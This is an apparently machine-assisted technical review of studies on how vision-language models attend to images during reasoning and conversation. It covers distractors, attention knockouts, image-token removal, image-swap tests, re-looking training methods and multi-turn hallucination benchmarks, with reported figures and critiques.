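In models that reason before answering, the content of the prompt can make the reasoning longer. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on maths problems with diagrams, to which they added one to four distractors. The textual distractors were plausible sentences in the prompt that were irrelevant to the answer, and the visual ones were extra figures beside the diagram.

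Textual and visual distractors both lowered accuracy, but only the textual ones made the reasoning substantially longer. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the average reasoning text grew from 2,558 words with one textual distractor to 3,181 with four. Sentences that mentioned a distractor accounted for 89% of the increase, or 41% under a stricter count of phrases. Almost every reasoning text mentioned the textual distractors, while only about a quarter mentioned the visual ones.

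The researchers also measured where attention from the generated tokens went, averaged over layers and heads. The table gives each share of attention and its ratio to the share expected if attention were spread evenly.

| Distractors added | Prompt's share, textual distractors | Ratio to even spread | Image's share, visual distractors | Ratio to even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.79% | 2.07 | 0.96% | 0.11 |
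| One | 7.97% | 1.88 | 2.04% | 0.15 |
| Two | 7.38% | 1.58 | 1.65% | 0.12 |
| Three | 7.33% | 1.37 | 1.75% | 0.13 |
| Four | 7.45% | 1.22 | 1.76% | 0.13 |

The image's share roughly doubled with the first visual distractor, mostly because the researchers enlarged the image to fit the distractor in. After that, neither the share nor the ratio changed much. The prompt's ratio fell with each added textual distractor. Bae and colleagues conclude that textual distractors keep competing for attention as their number grows, whereas visual ones stop after the first.

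The competition seems to occur largely through the reasoning text. The prompt received less attention overall even though it got longer, while the share going to the reasoning, which increasingly repeated the distractors, rose from 90.2% to 91.7%. The image's share fell only slightly, from 0.97% to 0.86%, so the textual distractors did harm without taking much direct attention from the image. These figures don't include information that had already spread from the image to other tokens.

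Distractors act partly by making the reasoning longer, so a test that forced all the reasoning to be equally long would remove part of their effect. Reasoning can also get longer because the model sees the image poorly. When the researchers reduced the images in their object-recognition test to 128 or 256 tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reasoned for longer and was less accurate, even though the question text stayed the same.

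## Does low attention mean that the image is being ignored?

A token with a low image attention share may still use information from the image, because earlier text tokens, such as those of the user's question, can hold a copy of that information. This is the main reason to doubt that falling attention harms grounding. If the copying happens before the reply starts, a decline in attention during the reply may do little harm. Knockout and token removal can test this.

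### Blocking the routes one at a time

Kaduri and colleagues measured how much their knockouts changed the descriptions of 80 photographs by InternVL2-76B, an 80-layer model. GPT-4 listed the objects in each description and matched them with the objects in the model's normal description. The resulting F1 score combines the fraction of objects in the new description that also appear in the normal one with the fraction of objects in the normal description that reappear in the new one. It measures agreement with the model's normal description, not with the photo. GPT-4's matching is noisy, so even knockouts that changed almost nothing scored only about 0.8.

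When the generated words could not attend to the image in any layer, F1 was 0.4. The descriptions lost details. For example, they mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel it was standing on, and called a marine's white cap black. When the researchers instead stopped the prompt's text from attending to the image, F1 was zero, even though the generated words could still attend to every image token. The model apologised repeatedly instead of describing the image. An apology names no objects, so F1 would be zero even if the model still had visual information.

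Another test resembles a follow-up question in a chat. The model processed a photo with the request "describe the image", then answered new yes-or-no questions using only part of what it had stored. The table shows its percent accuracy on MME, a benchmark of such questions.

| What the model could use | Colour questions | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The full photo, processed again for each question | 86.7 | 84.8 |
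| Stored prompt text and 5% of the image tokens | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| Stored prompt text only | 46.7 | 61.0 |

With the text alone, accuracy on colour was no better than guessing. So the copy made for a general request doesn't hold every detail a user may ask about later. But the few image tokens that had received the most attention were enough to restore most of the accuracy.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced the copying through the layers of four LLaVA models. They used six types of question with one-word or short answers, and kept mainly the questions that the models answered correctly. They then blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative drop in the probability of the right answer.

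In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking attention from the question tokens to the image in the earliest layers lowered that probability by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 caused a second drop, of about 21% in four of the six question types. The first drop came mostly from blocking patches outside the relevant objects, and the second from blocking patches showing those objects. The question tokens thus seem to receive information about the general scene first and the relevant object later. In the middle layers, the last position of the prompt, which produces the answer, then receives information from the question tokens. Blocking that step lowered the probability by up to about 30%.

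The direct route from the image to the last position hardly mattered for most question types, which seems inconsistent with the details InternVL2-76B lost when its generated words could not attend to the image. The difference may come from the tasks, because a generated paragraph contains many details that are not in the request, while a question about a bus already identifies the relevant object. These percentages also probably understate how much information each route carries, because blocking a route in nine layers leaves it open in the others.

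### Which text tokens hold the copy?

Later work supports the idea that image information is copied, but finds a different destination. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters to name the main object in a photo in a single word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image information went to the marker that opens the model's turn and to the final token of the prompt, with no significant amount going to the question tokens. Keeping only those destinations preserved 97.7% of the answer's logit, relative to a reduced model that already used only the most important heads.

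The final token, which produces the answer, had the largest effect. In this task, then, much of the information travelled directly, by the route that Zhang's group found negligible. The result is compatible with the knockouts in InternVL2-76B, because the stored prompt text there was 60 tokens long. That is far longer than the words "describe the image", so it must include template text such as role markers.

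Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, provide newer evidence about the question tokens. They used one set of images to select the 100 attention heads in which the question tokens attended most to the relevant object. Using other images, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B multiple-choice questions about what a photo showed and blocked those heads from attending to the image. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the right answer and subtracted the drop for a photo that matched none of the options.

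Blocking the heads at every position caused a net fall of 0.126, and blocking them only at the question and answer-option tokens caused a net fall of 0.140. Blocking the same heads only at the last position had no effect (0.000). The difference from Kim's result may come from the prompts, because multiple-choice options name objects that their tokens can attend to in the photo, while "what is the main object?" names none. There may be no single place where vision-language models keep the copy.

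### Removing the image during the reply

If the text already contains the information needed for the answer, the image should be unnecessary once the model has started replying. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026, *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*) tested this in eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Models store the keys and values of past tokens to avoid recomputing them. After a set number of generated tokens, the researchers deleted the stored keys and values of every image token in every layer, so the image attention share was exactly zero from then on.

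They report that removing up to 59% of the prompt's tokens reduces accuracy very little. The 59% figure matches Qwen3-VL-2B on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions with misleading images, where accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.8% after removal at 50 tokens. Other tasks needed the image for longer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B in percent.

| Benchmark | Image kept | Removed after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
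|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 75.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| MMStar (mixed perception and reasoning) | 62.3 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| WeMath (maths with diagrams) | 74.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

On LogicVista, removing the image early cut accuracy almost in half, and accuracy was still four points lower when the image was kept for 300 tokens. Sammani and Deligiannis recommend removing it at 200 tokens as the best general compromise, which shortens the prompt by only about 22% on average.

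Some of the recovery in the later columns is also less informative than it looks, because a short answer can end before the image is removed. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote 109 tokens on average, so removing the image after 200 tokens did not affect most of its answers. Removing it after 50 tokens is a better test there, and that still lowered the score only slightly.

For video, Sammani and Deligiannis report that up to 65% of the prompt can be removed without affecting performance. This held for the smaller models on some tests, but Qwen3-VL-32B's score on MVBench fell from 68.0% to 62.5% when the video was removed after 50 tokens.

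These experiments can't show whether the models kept a copy of the image's contents in the residual stream or in the text they wrote. The prompts asked the models to describe their thinking briefly, and 50 tokens are enough to describe the main contents of an image. Either kind of copy would let a model continue after the image was removed, but it would also preserve any mistake, because the model could no longer check the copy against the image.

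The effect of removing the image also depends on the depth of the layers. Removing the image tokens from the last five layers, this time from the start, changed Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by less than half a point on three of the four benchmarks and lowered it by three points on MMStar. Removing them from the last 15 layers lowered its WeMath score from 74.3% to 53.9%. In InternVL2-76B, Kaduri and colleagues found that blocking the image from layer 40 onwards had little effect. When only layers 20 to 40 could take information from the image, F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81.

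The text-dominance index from Wu and colleagues was usually highest in the last layers. Those layers seem to depend on the image least, so a low share of attention to the image there is weak evidence that the model is ignoring it.

### When falling attention could still cause errors

The removal results count against the simplest version of the claim, that replies go wrong because their later words attend less to the image. If removing that attention entirely lowers the score by one point, a gradual decline can hardly explain many errors on the same task. The claim remains plausible on LogicVista, where the text still lacked information needed for the answer. Long captions may be similar, since each new object is a detail the model hasn't yet written down, but none of these removal tests used captions.

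In a conversation, attention from the user's new question to the image may be more important. Suppose that after a long chat about the trip, the user asks for the number on the back of the bus. The earlier text probably doesn't contain it, so the tokens of the new question have to get it from the photo. If dilution or distance weakens their attention to the photo, they may copy too little information from it, and the model then has to generate the whole answer from that incomplete copy.

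Xu and colleagues' experiments with long essays fit this explanation, because essays between the image and the question affect the tokens that do the copying. One model regained accuracy when they restored the image keys' distance, which is causal evidence that weaker attention can reduce accuracy. But this evidence concerns attention while the model reads the question, not the decline in attention while it writes the answer.

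### Attention as a marker of use

Even where attention matters, the total going to the image may be a poor guide to how much the model uses it. Kim and colleagues measured the contribution of individual heads. Blocking one head at a time told them little, because other heads compensated. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. They therefore blocked many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model:

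$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top \theta + b$$

Here $x$ has one entry per head, which is 1 if the head can use the image and 0 if it can't. $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted logit of the answer, on a scale where blocking every head gives 0 and blocking none gives 1. Each entry of $\theta$ estimates one head's contribution, and $b$ is a constant. This model explained at least 77% of the variance in every network tested. The estimated contributions did not correlate significantly with how much attention the heads gave to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended heavily to the image but contributed little.

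Attention was a better guide to how much individual image tokens contributed, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Still, many heavily attended tokens didn't matter, and some background tokens mattered even though they looked irrelevant. This fits the earlier evidence of attention sinks in the background.

Kadir and Sonntag blocked the 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend most to the image from attending to it. The net effect was −0.002, no more than from blocking random heads in the same layers. The model could therefore do without these heads, although they may still carry image information, since other heads may have compensated. By contrast, heads selected for question tokens attending to the right object had an effect 17 to 19 standard deviations above that of 250 random sets.

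Attention can therefore identify heads that the model needs, provided that it is measured from the right tokens to the right part of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, heads selected by the last token's attention failed the same test, but in Qwen3.5-9B, a set selected this way was about as necessary as the other sets.

Random controls mattered most when the researchers tried to steer the model by forcing chosen heads to attend to one part of a picture. No chosen set worked better than random heads from the same layers. Single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a chosen set with just one random set, as earlier studies did, could make almost any choice look good or bad.

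### Does attention predict hallucination?

In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 faithful outputs from LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,000 that contained hallucinations. They summed the post-softmax attention on all image tokens and averaged it over every layer and head. The two distributions largely overlapped, both at the most recent text position and across the last 32, so the hallucinated outputs showed no overall shortage of attention to the image. Zheng and colleagues' AUROC for the same model, which was slightly worse than chance, is consistent with this.

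Attention to the tokens before the image, mainly the system message, separated the two groups better, with an AUROC of 82%. Yu and colleagues conclude that certain heads fall back on language priors at the moment of decision. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because they weighted each head's attention to the system message by how well it separated the same 2,000 outputs, but took a plain average for the image. Image attention might also have done better with fitted weights. The tokens before the image include the first token, a common attention sink, so some of the heads may have been idle.

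The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*. They sorted about 3,000 object words from 500 captions, also generated by LLaVA-1.5-7B, into nine equal groups by attention to the image. About 28% of the words in the lowest-attention group named objects that weren't in the image, compared with about 9–12% in the groups with more attention. They use the same attention score to decide when to apply their steering method, BRACS.

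Their score isn't an attention share. It is the average match between a word's query and the image keys before the softmax:

$$h = \frac{1}{H n_v} \sum_{m=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n_v} \frac{q_m \cdot k_{m,j}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, $n_v$ the number of image tokens, $q_m$ the word's query in head $m$ and $k_{m,j}$ the key of image token $j$. The score $h$ and the attention share can move independently. If every score in a head, for text and image alike, drops by one point, $h$ falls but the share stays the same, because the softmax depends only on differences. If the text gets longer while the query and the image keys stay the same, the share falls and $h$ doesn't.

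The average score and the image's share of attention also respond differently when a single image token matches the query well. Suppose that all 576 image tokens in one head have equal scores and one of them then gains 10 points. The head's average score rises by only 0.017, but the image's total weight before normalisation becomes about 39 times as large. The average mostly reflects how well the query fits the image as a whole, while the share depends heavily on the best-matching patches and the competing text, so one measure can predict hallucination when the other doesn't.

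The two studies also differ in what they average. Jana and colleagues scored individual words within a layer, whereas Yu's group compared outputs using an average over all 1,024 heads. If all heads started with the same share of image attention and 20 of them lost half of it, the average would fall by only about 1%. A failure in a few important heads could easily go undetected because the two distributions overlap.

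Both findings can therefore be correct, but the link between low attention scores and invented words doesn't show that low attention causes the invention. When a model writes about a car that isn't in the photo, no patch shows a car, so the query may match the image poorly because the object is missing. Invented objects also tend to come late in captions, and Jana and colleagues sorted the words by attention alone, so position could account for part of the pattern. The score is also limited as a detector of invented words, since about 72% of the words in the least-attended group named objects that were in the photo.

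## Do models look at the image again during long reasoning?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they produce much of the text that competes with the image. The working often includes phrases such as "let me check the figure again". But a model can write such a phrase without using the image any more than before.

### Stopping early and replaying the image

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* uses the term "visual forgetting" to mean that a model relies less on the image as it reasons. The researchers cut off the reasoning of three open 7-billion-parameter models at various points and made them answer immediately. As the models reasoned for longer, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, and on MMStar and HallusionBench it fell more than two points from its peak.

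GPT-5 then classified the errors of one model, Vision-R1, labelling 55% as errors of perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33% as errors of logic. Stopping the reasoning early corrected 15% of the wrong answers at one or more of four stopping points, but no single point corrected more than 9%. Some of these corrections may be luck, because four attempts give a model more chances to guess right.

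There is little evidence that attention to the image declines. The researchers plotted it for only one maths problem, in which the share of Vision-R1's attention on the image fell to a negligible level within about 250 tokens. To test whether forgetting the image causes errors, they interrupted the reasoning at four points. They either showed the image again at lower resolution in a new user turn (visual replay) or inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image" into the model's own reply (a focus prompt).

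Visual replay raised VLAA-Thinker's average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 51.7% to 53.2% and Vision-R1's from 53.4% to 54.7%. The focus prompt raised both by 0.6 points. These gains are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that forgetting is the fundamental cause holding multimodal reasoning back. Replay eliminated only about 3% of Vision-R1's errors, lowering its error rate from 46.6% to 45.3%.

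Replay may understate the effect of forgetting because of the lower resolution and the interruptions. But many perception errors probably occur when the model first processes the image, and processing it again could easily repeat them. The small gains from replay are also consistent with the token-removal experiments, where several tasks needed the image only briefly.

A different test in the same paper provides better evidence of forgetting. The researchers stopped Qwen2.5-VL-7B at different points in its reasoning and asked it to judge short claims about the image, such as whether a bus was facing the camera. GPT-5 had written the claims without seeing the question, so the model's reasoning was unlikely to contain the answers. Accuracy fell towards chance (50%) as the reasoning went on, though interrupting a calculation with an unrelated claim may explain part of the fall. A model that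 gets much worse at reading the image could still make few extra errors if the later steps rarely need new details from the image.

### Swapping the image

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models that write "let me check" actually look at the image again. Suppose a model is shown a photo of a red bus, reasons that the bus is red and writes that it will look again. Before it continues, the researchers replace the photo with one of a blue bus. If the model looks again, it should change its answer to blue.

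The test has 800 pairs of similar pictures, taken or adapted from four maths and science benchmarks. Each pair has one question, with a different answer for each picture. The model reasons about the original picture and reaches an answer. The researchers then swap in the other picture, add "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the reasoning, and let the model continue the same reply. They grade its final answer against the new picture.

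In a second version, the model's reply ends before the check, and a user message then asks the model to check the image again. The table gives accuracy in percent. Instruct models are the ordinary versions, and thinking models are trained to reason at length.

| Model | New picture alone | After swap, phrase in reply | After swap, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 67.5 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
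| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 75.8 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 79.5 | 61.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 81.8 | 36.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B Instruct | 72.5 | 49.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B Thinking | 79.0 | 26.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 82.8 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4 | 34.1 | 85.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B Instruct | 57.0 | 29.0 | – |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B Thinking | 76.0 | 19.6 | – |
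| Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct | 46.3 | 21.4 | – |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Thinking | 65.4 | 27.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B Instruct | 49.5 | 29.4 | – |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 47.5 | 28.6 | – |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 51.3 | 27.5 | – |

With the phrase in the reply, every model lost at least 17 points, and ERNIE's thinking model lost 56. Shi and colleagues report slightly different losses, because their baseline matches the figures their appendix lists for the original pictures. In the Qwen3-VL, ERNIE and Kimi families, the thinking models lost about 1.5 to 2.6 times as many points as the instruct models. OpenVLThinker and VL-Rethinker, reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost about as many points as the ordinary model. Larger thinking models did no better than smaller ones.

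After the swap, the network reprocessed the whole sequence from the start, so any image information in the text tokens' residual streams came from the new picture. Only the written words still described the old one. These errors therefore come from the model following its own text, not from an outdated internal copy of the image.

A model could detect the new picture and still get the maths wrong, so accuracy doesn't show how often it looked again. Shi and colleagues therefore also swapped in unrelated pictures and counted how often the model detected the change. When the phrase appeared in the model's own reply, the instruct version of Qwen3-VL-235B detected the change in 70% of cases, but the thinking version did so in only 36%. For the 8B model, the figures were 69% for the instruct version and 53% for the thinking version. When a user made the request, all four versions detected the change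 in 89% to 98% of cases.

The researchers inserted the phrase themselves, but this doesn't seem to explain the failures. Similar phrases appeared in 93–97% of the thinking models' ordinary answers. When the swap came at one of those phrases, the two Qwen3-VL thinking models scored about 35%, close to their results with the inserted phrase.

Swapping the image creates a conflict that is rare in ordinary use, where the reasoning describes the image the model still has. The results show that a phrase like "let me check the figure again" is weak evidence that a model has checked, but they don't measure how many ordinary answers are wrong because the model failed to look.

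### Why does a user's request work better?

Models did worse after the image swap when they had already written more reasoning. On MathVerse, a test of maths problems with diagrams, Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking scored 96.5% with no earlier reasoning, 58.5% when the researchers kept the first quarter of it, and 22.5% when they kept all of it. Longer reasoning also contains more claims about the original image, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

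The user's request is more informative because it leaves the full reasoning in place and adds only a few words. The same model averaged 34.1% accuracy when the phrase was in its reply and 85.4% when the user made the request. The text was about equally long in both cases, so dilution can't explain the difference.

Adding the turn markers without a message wasn't enough, and the model scored 37.9%. Inserting an alarming notice about an "image hash mismatch" into the reply raised its score to 47.8%. The request seems to need both a new turn and a meaningful instruction to work, perhaps because training teaches models to act on user messages but to stay consistent with their own text.

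Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. They measured attention to the image, apparently in percent, over the 100 tokens before and after each intervention. In layer 55 of Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, both interventions increased it, but the phrase increased it less (from 1.35 to 2.41) than the request did (from 0.65 to 2.85). In layer 57, attention after the intervention was almost the same for both, at 1.20 and 1.21, so the total attention to the image in a layer can't fully explain why the request worked so much better.

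Other measurements differ on whether such phrases increase attention to the image. Chu and colleagues found no increase when they prompted a model to write a reflection, while the single example in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* shows a sharp rise after the focus prompt. Shi and colleagues may have found an increase where Chu's group did not because they examined selected middle layers.

An intervention provides stronger evidence that attention matters. Doubling the attention weights on image tokens after the phrase raised accuracy from 46.6% to 54.5% in the instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B and from 36.6% to 54.8% in the thinking version. The thinking version's 54.8% is still well below the 67.5% it reached with a user's request.

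The researchers could test only the user's request on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a proprietary model, because its interface doesn't let them insert text into a reply. The model scored 86.1% with the picture swapped and 88.5% without a swap. They had to attach the new picture to the request, which probably made the change easier to notice.

### Methods that train models to look again

Chu and colleagues, who also proposed the theorem about declining attention, developed a training method called Qwen Look Again. They first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write reflections at any point in its reasoning. They then used that model's answers to train a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each time the new model starts a reflection, the system copies all the image tokens into the reply, directly before the reflection.

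This raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.3% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, and from 63.9% to 65.9% on MMStar. With the same reflections but no copied image tokens, the scores were 58.8% and 64.2%, so nearly all the gain came from the copied tokens. Copying only the quarter of the image tokens that had received the most attention lowered the MMMU score to 55.6%, worse than copying none. Answers also took about 2.6 times as long as the original model's and averaged 1,811 tokens, compared with 269.

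It also reduced the share of invented objects on CHAIR from 9.4% to 3.7%. Chu and colleagues scored only the final conclusion of each answer, which may mention fewer objects than an ordinary caption, so some of this improvement could come from shorter text.

In *ReGround*, Peng, Lv and Hu (2026) train a model to decide whether it needs to look at the image again and to write down what it should check. The system then shows the whole image again in a new turn, and the model revises its reasoning. A larger model wrote these notes for the training data, but the trained model writes its own. After training the model on about 68,000 examples, they run a round of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average.

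With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.0% on MathVista, a visual maths test, and from 64.7% to 71.5% on HallusionBench. A version that reflected in text without seeing the image again gained 1.7 and 3.6 points after the same two stages of training. Seeing the image again therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. Processing took about 1.8 times as long as with the original model.

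Peng and colleagues also replaced the model's own cue with "Please look at the image again carefully," while keeping the second looks at the same points. Accuracy fell to 67.4% on MathVista and 62.6% on HallusionBench, below the scores with no second look. They attribute this to the model second-guessing correct answers. In another experiment, they left out the training examples in which the model answers without a second look. The model then looked again on about 85% of questions instead of 32%, and its HallusionBench score fell by 2.5 points.

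An equally general request from the user worked well in the swap test, but there the correct answer always changes, so reconsidering can only help a model that had the original answer right. In ordinary use, the first answer is often correct, and a vague request to reconsider can do harm.

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, take a different approach that never shows the image again. They look for moments when a model's attention returns to the image after a stretch of reasoning in text. For each generated token $t$, they compute

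$$z_t = \frac{\max(0,\ a_t - \bar{a}_t)}{\bar{a}_t + \epsilon}$$

where $a_t$ is the image attention share in the middle layers, $\bar{a}_t$ is its average over the previous 16 tokens and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high $z_t$ marks what they call a visual revisit. They rescale it to a value $r_t$ between 0 and 1 and use it during training to decide how much credit each token gets for a correct answer:

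$$G_t = R \prod_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \gamma_{\text{base}} + \beta(\gamma_{\text{max}} - \gamma_{\text{base}})\, r_i$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the final answer, $T$ is the last token and $\beta$ controls the strength of the effect. Every $\gamma_i$ is below 1, so credit shrinks as it passes back from the answer to earlier tokens, but it shrinks less at revisits. A reasoning step followed by revisits therefore gets more credit than one at the same distance from the answer with no revisits after it.

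Blocking attention to the image at revisits lowered HallusionBench accuracy more than blocking it at random other positions. The larger drop may only reflect how much attention was removed, since attention to the image is higher at revisits, although Kang and colleagues report that raw attention strength doesn't explain their signal. Boosting attention to the image at would-be revisits in failed attempts also recovered some correct answers.

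The three methods used different baselines:

| Method | Change during use | Baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Look Again | Copies image tokens before each reflection | Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU +1.7, MathVision +1.3 |
| ReGround | Shows the image again after a specific cue | Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench +6.8, MathVision +2.8 |
| RECAP | None | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after supervised training | HallusionBench +6.5 |
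| RECAP | None | The same model after further training with GRPO | HallusionBench +3.8 |

The final scores can't be used to rank the methods because the methods started from different scores. RECAP rose from 60.1% to 66.6% on HallusionBench, ending only 1.9 points above ReGround's starting score. The comparison with GRPO is the fairest measure of what RECAP adds, since both versions used the same data and reward.

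### What does reinforcement learning change?

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* found that rewarding a model for reading the image accurately helped much more than rewarding it for attending to the image, which suggests that falling attention is not the main problem. Ordinary GRPO training gave an average accuracy of 51.6% on six benchmarks. Adding a reward for image attention raised it only to 51.8%, while a reward for correctly judging claims about the image during the reasoning raised it to 56.0%.

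Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, examined what changes inside a model during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO in four environments, including a grid of ice and holes called FrozenLake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The rewards depended on completing the task, but the models also improved by up to about 11 points on separate questions about still images from those environments, such as how many holes a picture showed. Supervised training on expert moves did not produce this improvement.

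Probes of the vision encoder's output showed no consistent improvement during training. In Sokoban, for instance, their accuracy stayed between 21% and 24%, but the accuracy of probes of the language model's 17th layer rose from 48% to 64%. The encoder therefore seems to have supplied much the same information throughout, while the language model got better at extracting it.

Attention shifted towards the image, but only slightly. Relative to an even spread, attention to the average image token rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while attention to the average text token fell from 2.70 to 2.66. Zhang and colleagues also added a fixed bonus to the image tokens' attention scores in the untrained model, which recovered part of the improvement on the image questions. So attention contributes to the gain, though they chose the size of the bonus by searching over possible values. These agents receive new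 images as they act, so the results may not apply to a model that reasons at length about one picture.

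## What happens to accuracy over several turns of conversation?

In a real conversation, the text after the photo is mostly questions about it and the model's answers, some of which may be wrong. Researchers use the term "hallucination snowballing" for an early mistake that leads to more mistakes. The clearest way to detect it is to ask the same question with and without the earlier turns, but not every test does this.

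### The first tests, in 2024

Park, Qian and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning*, using the EvalDial benchmark. They placed one question-and-answer exchange before ordinary questions and captioning tasks, and the tested model wrote the answer in that exchange itself. Some of the added questions were general ones that would suit any picture, such as what its dominant colour is. Others were random questions from another dataset, unrelated to the image.

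A second vision-language model wrote the adversarial questions about the image. The researchers repeatedly added random noise to this second model's prompt and kept the changes that moved the tested model's final answer further from the correct one. The table shows the average relative drop in score, in percent, compared with no earlier exchange. The caption scores measure similarity to captions written by people.

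| Model and task | After a general question | After a random question | After an adversarial question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, questions | 18.2 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| InstructBLIP, questions | 2.9 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 2.5 | 1.7 | 13.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, captions | 10.6 | 19.9 | 43.5 |
| InstructBLIP, captions | 52.8 | 50.4 | 59.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 2.4 | 3.4 | 21.0 |

MiniGPT-4 had the largest relative drop on questions, 37.7%. Its average accuracy fell from about 35% to 22%, or 13 percentage points. InstructBLIP had the largest relative drop on captions, 59.6%. Its caption score fell by more than half even after a harmless general question, so most of that drop probably has little to do with misleading content.

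The adversarial results are also close to a worst case, because the researchers searched for questions that lowered accuracy. Questions that GPT-4 wrote to mislead LLaVA-1.5 lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.2 points.

Adversarial exchanges after the first lowered accuracy only slightly more. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday photos, LLaVA-1.5 scored 55.8% with no earlier dialogue, 49.0% after one adversarial exchange and 48.5% after four. Repeating the test question up to four times lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the content of the exchange mattered more than its length, at least for such short text.

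Park and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how sensitive LLaVA's answer was to the earlier dialogue and to the image. The dialogue's share of the sensitivity averaged 37% for 500 hallucinated answers and 19% for 500 correct ones. This share distinguished hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of 93.5%, far better than the share of attention on the image distinguished real from invented objects in captions. But the hallucinated answers followed adversarial questions that the researchers had selected for their effect on the answer, which partly explains the dialogue's large share.

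### Five turns about an edited photo

Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested longer conversations in *VisDiaHalBench*, using 5,000 dialogues about edited photos. In most of the photos, they had changed an object's colour, for example turning a white frisbee brown. Turn 1 asks about the edited object and turn 2 about something related to it. Turn 3 refers to the object as it was before the edit, such as "the white frisbee", and turn 4 follows up on that, so neither question has a valid answer. Turn 5 repeats the first question with the original photo.

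The researchers also asked the turn 5 question outside the dialogue. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Model | Question alone | In dialogue, first answer wrong | In dialogue, first answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.0 | 62.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4V | 77.2 | 53.0 | 38.4 |
| Cheetah | 53.7 | 19.1 | 18.6 |

All three models did much worse in the dialogue than when asked the question alone. LLaVA and GPT-4V did worst when they had answered turn 1 correctly, which suggests that they repeated an answer true only of the edited photo. However, a model that always says "yes" would produce a similar pattern. If the question is whether the frisbee is white, "yes" is wrong for the brown frisbee at turn 1 and right for the white one at turn 5. The comparison with the question alone avoids this problem, though the change of photo during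 the conversation may also have confused the models.

Scores were also very low at turns 3 and 4, so Cao and colleagues tested the effect of history by moving those two questions to the start. LLaVA scored 0.07% on the turn 3 questions in their usual place and 0% when they came first, so it evidently accepted questions about absent objects even without a misleading history. GPT-4V did better without the earlier turns, rising from 38.7% to 44.2% on the turn 3 questions and from 17.8% to 27.4% on the turn 4 questions, but it still scored below 50% on both.

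### MM-Snowball

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, ICML, 2026), a newer benchmark, follows errors over six turns. The researchers built 4,992 dialogues and tested eleven models on a random 2,000 of them. They had a language model list facts about the objects in each photo, their attributes and their relations, then replaced one fact with a plausible false one, such as a leopard in place of a cheetah.

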